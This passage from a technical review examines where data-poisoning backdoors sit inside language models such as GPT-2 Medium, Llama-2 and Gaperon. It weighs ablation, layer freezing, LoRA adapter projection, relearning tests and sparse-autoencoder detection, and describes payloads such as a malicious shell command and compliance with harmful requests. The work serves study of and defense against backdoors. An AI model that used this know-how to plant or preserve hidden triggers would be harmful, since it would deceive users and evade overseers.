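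The same calculation could show what poisoned training did to "albert and james". It would give the score between "james" and "albert" with the weights from before fine-tuning, with the weights from after it, and with the old embeddings and the new matrix. If the score rose only with the new embeddings, the changes to the embedding table would be helping the model link the two names. This test would cover only the first attention layer, but it needs no prompts or toxicity classifier.

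Busigin and Pinter found that when a word is split into pieces in Llama 2 7B, attention brings the pieces together at one position and the MLP then combines them. Three heads in layer 1 (of 32, counted from 0) do most of this gathering. Their outputs align surprisingly weakly with the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement. The MLP has to build a usable representation of the word from this weak signal and the piece already at that position.

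When Busigin and Pinter scaled the output of layer 1's MLP from zero to its normal size, the similarity between the split word and the intact one rose smoothly. If trigger detection works the same way, the MLP could produce part of the signal for near misses such as "albert and thomas" instead of switching on only when the phrase is complete.

Models need more layers to rebuild longer words. The table gives the layer, counted from 0, by which the last piece of a word contains most of the information needed to rebuild the whole word. This is the first layer at which copying in the residual stream from a successful split closes at least 80 percent of the gap between failure and success. All the models except Llama 2 use learned position vectors, as GPT-2 Medium does.

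| Model | Layers in total | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 1.3B | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |

GPT-2 Medium is not among the twelve models tested, but GPT-Neo 1.3B and OPT 1.3B are, and they also have 24 layers. They reassemble words split into three tokens by layers 8 and 10 respectively (9 and 11 in Lamparth and Reuel's numbering). "Albert and james" has at least three tokens, so if it behaves like a split word, GPT-2 Medium should finish assembling it at about that depth. But removing an MLP weakened the backdoor most in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, and had no significant effect from layer 9 onward.

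Several explanations could reconcile these results. The backdoor may respond to a partly assembled phrase, which would be enough if the model only has to tell "albert and james" from ordinary fiction and not from similar pairs of names. The later MLPs may also take part in the assembly but overlap so much that no single one is necessary. Or the model may assemble phrases and split words at different layers. Busigin and Pinter say that even words the tokenizer always splits might work differently from the ones they tested.

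### The first MLP as an extension of the embedding

For a one-token trigger, the boundary between the embedding and the first MLP is partly arbitrary. *Copy Suppression* defines a token's *effective embedding* as the output of the first MLP when the first attention layer is switched off. Without attention, the other tokens can't affect this output, so it depends only on the token itself, like an entry in the embedding table. The MLP step is plausibly useful because GPT-2 uses the same table to read tokens and to predict them, and the first MLP can turn an entry into a form that suits later layers better.

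Poisoned training can make "love" stand out by changing the word's entry in the embedding table or by changing how the first MLP responds to that entry. Later layers would receive much the same signal in both cases. Either change would produce the cluster that Lamparth and Reuel measured after the first MLP in the toy model. Two training runs could combine these changes in different proportions, so a finding that the embeddings changed in one model might not hold in another.

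The effective embedding is only an approximation. *Copy Suppression* tests it on an attention head late in GPT-2 Small by removing everything from the head's input for certain tokens except the component along their effective embedding. The head had given these tokens an average attention weight of 0.21, and the median weight fell by 0.09. When the layers before the head could process each token without information from its neighbors, the median fell by only 0.06. Later layers therefore add to a token's representation even without its context, so changing the first MLP would not be the only substitute for changing the embedding table.

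This interchangeability ends when the trigger has several tokens, because a function of one token at a time gives "james" the same vector whether or not "albert" came before it. The first MLP can still help recognize the phrase, because it normally also receives information from earlier tokens through the first attention layer. To separate its two roles, one could run the backdoored GPT-2 Medium on triggered prompts and replace the first MLP's output at "albert", "and" and "james" with their effective embeddings. If the ASR stayed near 0.29, the first MLP would be contributing only the identity of each word, and later layers would have to recognize the phrase.

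## Freezing modules in training and stripping them from adapters

Every test so far was a search for the modules that a finished backdoor uses. A backdoor's location could also mean the modules that training has to change for the backdoor to form, or the weights that hold the change afterward. These can differ. For example, the last MLP of Gaperon-8B also handles ordinary French, so the backdoor may rely on it even if the poisoned training hardly changed it. Training might also put a backdoor in layer 3 when that layer is trainable and in layer 16 when layer 3 is frozen.

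Researchers can *freeze* a module, keeping its weights fixed during the poisoned fine-tuning, to test whether training has to change that module to learn the backdoor. They can also train the backdoor into a LoRA adapter and then delete parts of the adapter to find out which weights hold the change.

### Toy models with frozen MLPs

A frozen module still processes its input, using the weights it had before the poisoned training. When Lamparth and Reuel froze the toy models' MLPs, the models still learned a backdoor, but it was weaker and training took 50 percent longer. The share of negative words after the trigger was 60 percent lower, which would be about 0.14 with two sentiments or 0.09 with three when compared with the unrestricted models.

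The strongest backdoors came from runs that left MLPs free to change, especially those that trained only the embeddings and the first MLP. This is the study's most direct support for the combination of early MLPs and embeddings, because changing those two parts alone was enough to create a strong backdoor. However, Lamparth and Reuel give no scores for these runs, and they don't mention a run that trained the embeddings with the third MLP instead of the first. If the toy models, like GPT-2, use the same embedding table to read and predict words, training the embeddings also changes how the models turn their internal state into predictions.

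### Freezing early or late MLPs in GPT-2 Medium

Lamparth and Reuel froze individual MLPs and one combination of modules in GPT-2 Medium (24 layers, counted from 1), then fine-tuned the model on the same poisoned data.

| Frozen during fine-tuning | ASR | ATR | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
| MLP in layer 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3.24 |
| MLP in layer 13 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
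| MLP in layer 16 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 3.24 |
| MLP in layer 22 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
| Embeddings and MLPs in layers 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3.25 |

Freezing the layer 2 MLP during training halves the ASR, as one would expect if early MLPs matter most. But freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 lowers the ASR at least as much, although removing single modules that late in the finished model had no significant effect.

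Lamparth and Reuel's explanation is that freezing a module changes what training can do, so the backdoor may form elsewhere. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why freezing one MLP, which holds only 2.4 percent of the model's parameters, should weaken the backdoor so much. Freezing the layer 22 MLP should have little effect if training can put the backdoor elsewhere, and also if it can't, because the finished backdoor doesn't seem to need that MLP. Fine-tuning with the layer 2 MLP frozen and then removing modules one at a time could show whether the backdoor moves, but Lamparth and Reuel report no such test.

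Freezing may lower the ASR only because the model learns the backdoor more slowly. In the toy models, the backdoor took more training steps to appear when the MLPs were constrained. GPT-2 Medium was trained for only three epochs, and an ASR of 0.29 suggests that its backdoor was still far from fully learned, so anything that slows learning could lower the score. If so, training the frozen models for longer should bring the ASR back up.

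The higher ASR with nothing frozen could also be due to chance, because it comes from a single training run. Even if freezing had no effect, that run would have the highest ASR of the six one time in six. The other five results all fall between 0.10 and 0.14, so chance is not the most likely explanation, but ruling it out would require repeating the unfrozen run a few times.

Freezing the embeddings along with two early MLPs gave the lowest ASR, 0.10. With the hypothetical 100 prompts from the earlier estimates, the difference from the 0.14 for layer 2 alone would be less than one standard error. Lamparth and Reuel report no run that froze only the embeddings, so it's unclear whether the embeddings contributed anything.

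The choice of layers can matter in other set-ups. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) ranks layers by how much the model's internal representation shifts at each one. Freezing the five layers with the largest shifts blocked a backdoor more effectively than freezing the five with the smallest. But the high-shift layers also seem to learn better in general, so freezing them may hinder learning of any kind, including learning a backdoor. On two ordinary data sets, fine-tuning only these layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a lower test loss than fine-tuning only the others.

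Constraining training can weaken backdoors even without targeting any particular layer. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models learn the link between trigger and payload faster than the ordinary task because the link is a simpler pattern. Changing the training to favor more detailed patterns brought the average ASR below 15 percent on several data sets. A lower ASR under constrained training is therefore weak evidence about where the backdoor would otherwise have formed.

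### Deleting parts of an adapter

A LoRA adapter leaves the original weights $W_0$ of a matrix unchanged and adds a small trainable product:

$$W' = W_0 + \beta B A$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the input to a few numbers, often eight, and $B$ maps these to a vector that is scaled by the constant $\beta$ and added to the module's output. Deleting the adapter's part for one module returns that module to its original weights. Mean ablation also stops the module's normal computation, so deleting adapter parts shows more cleanly which weights hold a learned change.

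In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the adapter weights for the MLPs or for one of the four attention matrices, in all layers at once. The adapters teach Llama-2-7B to solve math problems and also contain a backdoor. One backdoor makes the model mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. The other makes it negative about Joe Biden, which they measured by having GPT-3.5 rate how positive the responses were from 0 to 100.

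| Part deleted | Responses mentioning Amazon | Positivity about Biden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 31.8 |
| Attention: query | 95% | 32.6 |
| Attention: key | 90% | 29.7 |
| Attention: value | 75% | 63.3 |
| Attention: output | 82.5% | 58.7 |
| MLPs | 35% | 68.7 |
| Adapter trained without a backdoor | 0% | 76.2 |

The MLPs clearly matter most for the Amazon backdoor. General damage to the model can't explain the drop, since its math score without the MLP part was as good as with a clean adapter. But for the Biden backdoor, deleting the value part undoes about 71 percent of the change in positivity, close to the 83 percent from deleting the MLP part. The balance between MLPs and attention therefore depends on the payload, even with the same model and the same kind of training.

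The attention results also have a pattern that Liu and colleagues don't discuss. Deleting the adapter's parts for the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, has almost no effect, while the parts for the value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies, do matter. The original model apparently already attends to words like "Biden" well enough, so training only has to change what the heads copy.

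The comparison somewhat favors the MLPs. If the adapter covers all three matrices of each MLP at the same rank as the attention matrices, its MLP part has about 5.5 times as many parameters as its value part. Deleting all four attention parts together would be a fairer test, but Liu and colleagues don't report doing so. Their Amazon rates are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests about 40 test questions, so the smaller differences could be noise. They deleted each part from every layer, so their results don't separate the effects of early and late MLPs.

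Lamparth and Reuel suggested that training LoRA adapters only on attention modules should make models more resistant to backdoors. The Biden results give reason to doubt this, since the attention parts evidently hold much of that backdoor. A proper test would train an adapter with no MLP part, because training might then put more of the backdoor in attention.

### Early, middle and late layers of an adapter

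*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) includes the comparison by depth that is missing from Liu and colleagues' work. Fu and Gao trained a rank-8 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers, numbered from 0, on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger is a code comment at the end of the instruction, and the payload is a malicious shell command.

Instead of deleting parts of the adapter, they *projected out* one direction from each. They ran 12 instructions with and without a set of suffixes, recorded how each suffix changed the output of each adapted matrix, and found the direction $u$ in which these changes varied most. They then removed that direction from $B$:

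$$B' = (I - \alpha\, u u^{\top})\, B$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the adapter can no longer add anything along $u$. A smaller $\alpha$ removes only part of the component. Fu and Gao's ASR is the share of 240 prompts that produce the shell command. These prompts combine the same 12 instructions with 20 suffixes, only one of which is the trigger from training.

Full projection lowered the ASR from 60.4 percent to zero when applied to all MLPs, but only to 46.2 percent when applied to all attention modules. The edit to the MLPs was much larger, so Fu and Gao repeated the test with smaller values of $\alpha$, chosen so that every edit changed the adapter's $B$ weights by the same total distance, 21.5 percent of their overall size.

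| Where they projected | Size of full edit | ASR, full edit | ASR, equal edits | Squared weight removed, equal edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 0% |
| All modules | 58.7% | 0.0% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| MLPs | 54.6% | 0.0% | 30.4% | 18.8% |
| Attention | 21.5% | 46.2% | 46.2% | 4.6% |
| Layers 0 to 7 | 25.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 6.4% |
| Layers 8 to 15 | 32.9% | 54.2% | 66.7% | 9.5% |
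| Layers 16 to 23 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 13.1% |

When the edits are equal, editing the late layers works best, while editing the early layers makes the payload more common. Editing MLPs still works better than editing attention, but by a much smaller margin than before. Fu and Gao conclude that the last third of the network produces the payload, and they reject the idea that the backdoor is only in the MLPs.

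The edits change the weights by the same distance but remove different amounts of squared weight, as the last column shows. For example, halving a component of size 2 and deleting one of size 1 both change the weights by a distance of 1, but the first removes 3 units of squared weight and the second only 1. For the same reason, the MLP edit removed four times as much squared weight as the attention edit, and the late-layer edit twice as much as the early-layer one. This could explain part of the advantage of MLPs and late layers, but not all of it, because the late-layer edit removed less than the MLP edit and still worked better.

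These results are also weaker evidence about trigger detection than the ASR suggests. The small Qwen model responded to the real trigger on all 12 instructions, so an overall rate of 60.4 percent means it also responded to the other 19 suffixes, which include "hello" and "123", about 58 percent of the time. The 3-billion-parameter version had an overall rate of 5.4 percent, almost exactly what the real trigger alone would produce. The larger model had learned the specific trigger, but Fu and Gao compared layers only in the smaller one, which had mostly learned to react to suffixes.

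The accidental trigger rate, the share of ordinary prompts that produced the shell command, is more revealing. It rose from 8.3 to 66.7 percent when Fu and Gao edited only the early or middle layers, so the edited model produced the command almost as often without a suffix as with one. They attribute the rise to damage to the model's general representations, which makes the model fall back on the memorized command. But the rise would also be expected if the adapter's earlier layers distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones and its late layers write the command. In that case, the fact that editing the early layers does not lower the ASR would be evidence that they are important for detection.

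The 240 prompts repeat only 12 instructions, 20 times each, so they are not independent and neither reading is secure. Fu and Gao have a separate set of 50 unseen instructions but don't report the layer comparison on it. They also don't divide the MLPs by depth, so the late-layer result could come from MLPs, attention or both.

A more basic limitation of projection is that the direction it removes isn't specific to the trigger. When Fu and Gao replaced the suspicious suffixes with polite phrases such as "thank you", they got nearly the same direction, and removing it also eliminated the payload. Both directions are close to the one in which $B$ has its strongest effect on any input. When they applied the method to a harmless adapter that had taught the model to give short replies, the average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, about three quarters of the way back to the original model's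 141. Projection therefore shows where the adapter's strongest effects support the payload, but not which of those effects recognize the trigger.

The backdoor is also not always held in a single direction. In Spark-X2.6-4B, the one model where the method failed, the real trigger still worked every time after projection. The payload disappeared only after Fu and Gao shrank all of $B$ to 30 percent of its size, which suggests that the backdoor was spread over all eight directions. A trigger based on sentence structure rather than fixed words was also harder to remove. Projecting out one direction left it with an ASR of 54.2 percent, even in the small Qwen model.

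### Suppressed backdoors can return

Even when the payload no longer appears, the weights may still contain most of what the model needs to produce it. Fu and Gao tested this by merging the edited adapter into the model, attaching a new adapter, and training it on five poisoned examples. They ran the same training on models that never had the backdoor. The table gives the ASR on 12 prompts with the real trigger.

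| Starting point | ASR after one pass | ASR after two passes | Loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never backdoored | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Backdoored adapter with $B$ set to zero | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| One direction projected out of $B$ | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Six directions projected out of both $A$ and $B$ | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% | 41.7% | 3.02 |

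Removing one direction from each matrix had seemed to remove the backdoor, but a single training pass through five examples restored it completely. The original model had not learned the backdoor at all after the same pass. The difference also appeared in a larger test with 50 prompts and three training runs. Results from the second pass are less informative because the original model had also learned the backdoor by then.

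Fu and Gao found that the speed of relearning depends on how much of the adapter's response to the suffixes remains. Projecting out one direction left 58 percent of the response. As they removed more directions in successive rounds, the remaining response fell to 12 percent, and the ASR after one pass fell from 100 percent to zero. The overall size of the weights mattered much less. Adding random noise to the poisoned adapter more than doubled the size of its weights but did not prevent rapid relearning, whereas randomly rotating the columns of $B$ prevented it without changing their size.

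A backdoor should therefore count as removed if the model relearns it no faster than a clean model learns it. Setting $B$ to zero meets this standard. Projecting out six directions nearly meets it, although the slightly lower loss suggests that a trace of the backdoor remains.

Lamparth and Reuel describe their edits as removing the backdoor from the toy models, but they measured only whether the payload appeared. Removing one MLP leaves poisoned weights in the rest of the model, and these could allow the backdoor to return quickly. To test this in GPT-2 Medium, one could remove the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 from both a backdoored model and a clean one, then fine-tune each on the same few poisoned passages. If both models learned the backdoor at the same rate, the two MLPs would have held nearly all of the change caused by the original poisoning. If the backdoored model learned faster, much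 of that change would have to be in other weights.

Training on clean data can also leave a backdoor in place. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) fine-tuned backdoored BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA models on clean text classification tasks. With LoRA, the trigger still produced the attacker's label 84 to 100 percent of the time. Updating all the weights reduced this to as little as 9 percent in some cases and had almost no effect in others.

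Their explanation is that a LoRA update is usually too weak to outweigh the original weights. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that scaling up the update restores the correct label once the scale exceeds

$$s^{*} = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ measure the strength of the original weights and of the update, and $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures how strongly the original weights favor the attacker's label on triggered text. The last term, $\rho_{\text{eff}}$, is the update's support for the correct label minus its sensitivity to the trigger. As the scale grew, the ASR in LLaMA stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply, though very large scales also reduced accuracy on clean text.

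Luong and Chen call this forgetting, but by Fu and Gao's standard the backdoor is suppressed rather than erased. The poisoned weights remain beneath the adapter's update, so unloading the adapter restores the backdoored model.

### Does the location predict the best place to edit?

Editing Fu and Gao's adapter worked best in the late layers, but the model may recognize the trigger elsewhere. Similarly, the best layer for editing a fact may not be the one where patching locates it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, patching results explained at most 3.2 percent of the variation in edit success beyond what the choice of layer explained. Editing five layers at once, to match the number restored in patching, did not make patching results a better predictor of edit success. The relationship was strongest, but still weak, when the edited model received the same kind of noisy input as in the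 patching test.

*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that researchers mostly edit facts because facts are easy to define and score, which leaves open whether the patterns they find hold for other things models learn. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) argues that how localized a computation is depends on the task, with factual recall concentrated in a few places and associative reasoning spread across many. A backdoor could resemble either, since a fixed phrase that triggers a fixed command is much like a fact, while a change of tone may involve more of the model.

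Precise localization can still help limit side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing methods that rely on activation patching often alter similar but unrelated facts, and that its method, which selects individual neurons, does so less. For a backdoor, the equivalent would be disabling the trigger "albert and james" without changing how the model handles other pairs of names.

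In some models, the place that stores a fact is also the right place to edit it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model with a separate, directly addressable memory, in which one component supplies 93 to 98 percent of the weight when the model recalls a fact. Interfering with other components does not disrupt recall, and the model uses the same component when the fact is one step in a longer question. Ordinary transformers like GPT-2, however, lack such a memory.

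*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on where to intervene against backdoors. It studies backdoors that make Llama-3-8B comply with harmful requests. While the model runs, a vector added to its residual stream pushes it toward refusing, and the paper compares the effect of adding this vector at different groups of the model's 32 layers. The table gives the results for a backdoor with a fixed trigger word.

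| Layers steered | ASR | Accuracy on math problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 71.3% |
| Early | 100% | 0% |
| Middle | 0% | 0% |
| Last four | 63.6% | 71.0% |
| Last six | 42.4% | 71.3% |
| Last eight | 22.2% | 72.3% |

Steering the early or middle layers destroyed the model's ability to solve math problems, so neither ASR is much evidence about the backdoor. The 100 percent ASR may only mean that the test counted any output without a refusal as a success. As Huo and colleagues steered more of the late layers, the ASR fell steadily while accuracy held up. The late layers were the best place to intervene because they tolerated the added vector, and their advantage may have had nothing to do with where the model recognized the trigger.

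## Telling a module that detects the trigger from one that controls the behavior

Huo and colleagues' steering results suggest that recognizing the trigger and controlling the payload need separate tests. A part of a model is a *detector* if its activity distinguishes inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. It is a *control point* if changing its activity stops the payload on triggered inputs or produces it on ordinary ones.

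Suppose a backdoor makes a model continue in French, and a researcher runs 100 English prompts. Ten contain the trigger, 30 ask for a translation into French, and 60 do neither. Module A is active only on the ten triggered prompts, so it detects the trigger perfectly, but removing it changes nothing because no later module uses its output. Module B raises the scores of French words and is active on all 40 prompts that lead to French. Removing it stops both the payload and the translations, but the researcher can't use its activity to distinguish triggered prompts from translation requests.

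A common measure of detection is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of active cases that are triggered) with recall (the share of triggered cases that are active):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Module A has an F1 of 1.0. Module B has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 10/40, so its F1 is 0.4. A high F1 doesn't show that a module detected the trigger first, because any later module that receives the signal can respond to it.

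### Features that read the input and features that drive the output

The same division exists in models without backdoors. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 26 and 42 layers. The features are directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learned from the models' activations. Each feature's input score measures how well the words it favors match the words that activate it. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature makes the model produce those favored words.

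A feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Few features scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores.

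If backdoors follow this pattern, it is better to look for a trigger in early layers and change the payload in late ones. But the output score counts only the words that a feature favors. A feature for "albert and james" could make a model abusive through later modules and still score near zero because it never promotes "albert". The "primary" feature also changed the model's text, but not by producing "primary".

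### What classifiers can read in the early layers

The first evidence that early layers reveal triggers came from text classifiers. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer relative of BERT, using movie reviews, 5 percent of which were poisoned. The trigger was the meaningless word "bb" in one version and a biblical writing style in another. They froze RoBERTa and trained a small classifier on each layer's output to predict the reviews' labels, including the attacker's false ones.

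The classifiers on layers 0 to 4 reached a very low loss on the poisoned reviews for both triggers, but a much higher one on the clean reviews. The early layers were enough to detect the trigger but not to judge whether a review was positive. For the word-level trigger, the classifiers on layers 1 and 4 fitted the poisoned reviews within 300 training steps.

"bb" is unsurprisingly easy to find, since a one-token trigger has its own embedding. The writing style is more interesting, although the classifiers may detect it largely from archaic words. The result is limited evidence about detection in a backdoored model for two reasons. RoBERTa's own weights were frozen, so the layers being read had never learned the backdoor. Each classifier also contained a full transformer layer, with attention and an MLP, which could itself have combined the evidence for the trigger.

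The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a stricter experimental design for studying backdoored language models. Its classifiers use only the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs, so they can't do any further processing. The inputs in one comparison group contain a false trigger made of the real trigger's last word, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognizing the final token.

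Tang and colleagues turned their finding into a defense for people who fine-tune a model on data they don't trust. They attach a small "honeypot" classifier to an early layer, let it learn the poisoned examples first, and then train the main classifier while ignoring any example that the honeypot finds suspiciously easy. For an example $x$, they compute

$$W(x) = \frac{\text{honeypot's loss on } x}{\text{main classifier's recent average loss}}$$

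and ignore the example if $W(x)$ is below 0.1. With a recent average loss of 0.5, for instance, a poisoned review with a honeypot loss of 0.02 gets a weight of 0.04 and drops out, while a clean review with a loss of 0.6 gets 1.2 and stays in. The table shows the ASR, here the share of triggered reviews that RoBERTa-base assigns to the attacker's class.

| Trigger | No defense | Best of five other defenses | Honeypot |
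|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | 100% | 16% | 7% |
| Added sentence | 100% | 52% | 8% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 61% | 21% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 59% | 23% |

Accuracy on clean reviews fell by at most 2 percentage points. Against the word trigger, the defense kept the attack success rate below 10 percent when the honeypot read layers 0 to 3, but did worse with layers 4 to 6. The poisoned reviews still stood out in deeper layers. The defense probably did worse there because the honeypot can also learn the ordinary task from those layers, so a low loss no longer singles out the poisoned examples.

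The honeypot shows that early layers are useful for detecting the trigger, but it is not evidence that they control the behavior, because it determines which examples the main classifier learns from and never changes a trigger detector inside a finished model.

### Why a readable signal may have no effect

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives three reasons why an accurate classifier may not have found anything the model uses. The classifier may rely on something that merely correlates with the property of interest, later layers may ignore the information it detects, or the classifier may be powerful enough to fit noise.

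Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a classifier can read from a model and what affects the model's answer. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, then took an existing classifier that reads truth from layer 20 and split its direction into SAE features. Removing features that both the classifier relied on and the model's answer was sensitive to flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the classifier relied on flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the difference between the first two groups was smaller, with 12 percent of answers flipped for the first and 8.5 percent for the second.

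Activations can also affect a model's output even when classifiers can read little from them. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer activations changed the count, although classifiers could read little about the count from them. In the last layer, classifiers could read the count from activations that no longer affected it. The trigger signal that Kulumba and colleagues followed through Gaperon-8B is a similar case because classifiers for ordinary French miss it, although a classifier trained to recognize the trigger might have detected it.

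A trigger can even be readable in weights that the backdoor doesn't need. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) kept the embeddings frozen and fine-tuned small models, including GPT-2 Medium, to agree with a user's wrong answer after a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar then compared the weights with those of the original model and searched for the token that produced the most unusual response in the weight changes. The search used the attention and MLP input matrices in even-numbered layers from 0 to 8. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the top candidate was part of the trigger.

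Restoring all of those matrices to their original values left the ASR at 97 percent. The early layers could still matter, because the odd-numbered layers and the output matrices kept their changes. When Khilar reset layers cumulatively from the bottom, the backdoor depended on roughly the first eight, with the required depth ranging from 7 to 15 layers in three models. No single block of four layers was necessary. The early layers therefore held the backdoor redundantly, and restoring the weights that revealed the trigger was not enough to remove it.

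### Testing both roles in the Gaperon models

Antoun and colleagues applied both tests to the language-switching backdoors in Gaperon-1B (16 layers) and Gaperon-8B (32 layers), counting layers from 0. They trained SAEs on three kinds of activation: the output of a layer's attention, the output of its MLP, and the residual stream after the whole layer. An SAE approximates an activation $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

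where each $d_j$ is a learned direction, $h_j$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. They trained most of the SAEs on 4 billion tokens. Triggered passages made up about 0.02 percent of the ordinary training mix and about 1 percent of an enriched version.

To find detectors, they compared three sets of inputs:

- 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate into the target language
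- 100,000 samples from the pretraining data, with all triggers removed

The translation requests matter because a feature for French output would respond to both them and the trigger. For each feature, the researchers calculated an F1 score for how well it separated the last token of the trigger from the tokens in the other two sets.

They then tested the ten features with the highest F1 in each SAE for control. For *ablation*, they replaced the activation with the SAE's approximation, set the chosen features to zero, and measured how much less often the model switched language. For *steering*, they added one feature's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger:

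$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

Here $m_j$ is an estimate of the feature's usual maximum and $\alpha$ ranges from 0.5 to 4. Each test used 100 prompts, and an automatic classifier identified the language of the output.

The table shows the best results for each kind of activation at layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, using SAEs trained on the enriched mix. The steering column gives the share of untriggered prompts on which the model switched language, and the ablation column gives the drop in that share for triggered prompts.

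| Language | Activation | F1 | Steering | Ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | MLP | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

All three kinds of activation contain near-perfect detectors, but only features in the residual stream give strong control. In the best French case, ablation cut the share of French outputs from 82 to 3 percent, and 89 percent of outputs were then English. For German, ablation removed the switch completely, but steering never produced it. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German in training for one direction to cause the switch.

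These figures are the best of four SAEs for each kind of activation, and the control results for French were less consistent than they appear in the table. Inserting two of the four residual-stream SAEs eliminated the switch before any ablation, so those ablation tests were invalid. The other two had ablation drops of 0.79 and 0.61, but steering rates of 0.89 and 0.04. Detection was much more consistent, at least in the MLP, where all four SAEs had a feature with an F1 of 1.00 for each trigger.

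The F1 scores also leave out the hardest comparison, because none of the three sets contains near misses, such as the trigger's tokens in a different order or other Latin words. A feature that responded only to "Magnificat", the last word of the French trigger, would probably score close to 1.00. The French and German triggers share no words, yet every residual-stream SAE at this layer had a feature that scored at least 0.997 for both, which is evidence against such a narrow response. But that feature might respond to any run of capitalized Latin, and it can't determine the output language by itself because it is active for both triggers.

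### Why MLP features at layer 15 were likely to fail

By layer 15, Gaperon-8B has already assembled the trigger into a signal in the residual stream. An MLP at that depth can read this signal and add its own response, which makes it a good detector. Setting that response to zero leaves the original signal in the stream, where later layers can still use it. Ablating a residual-stream feature removes the signal itself, whichever modules contributed to it.

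Strong control through the residual stream therefore shows that the signal passes through a layer, but not which module produced it. It isn't evidence that detection happens in attention rather than in the MLPs.

Antoun and colleagues also trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer except layer 0. In Gaperon-1B, ablating features lowered the French rate by at least 0.8 in layers 2 to 8, roughly from an eighth of the way through the network to the middle. In Gaperon-8B, ablation worked through much of the early and middle network. The trigger signal can therefore be used to control the behavior soon after it forms, whereas the early features Arad and colleagues studied generally hardly promoted any output. Ablation works by removing a signal that later layers need, so the feature doesn't have to promote French words itself.

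The last layer of Gaperon-8B failed both tests. Its top French feature was active on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but only 19 percent of its activity came from them, giving an F1 of 0.32. It mostly promoted common French words. Ablating the three candidate features raised the French rate from 71 to 77 percent, and steering with them never produced a French rate above 3 percent. Yet a gradient-based estimate of each feature's effect on the next token ranked all three among the top 20 on most prompts. By this layer, the model is already set to produce French, and the features reflect that.

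### The choice of SAE matters as well as the layer

A control test can fail because of the SAE rather than the model. At layer 8 of Gaperon-1B, the SAEs trained on the ordinary mix gave a French steering rate of up to 0.98 but an ablation drop of at most 0.05. At the same layer of the same model, the residual-stream SAE trained on the enriched mix gave an ablation drop of at least 0.8 but a steering rate of at most 0.04.

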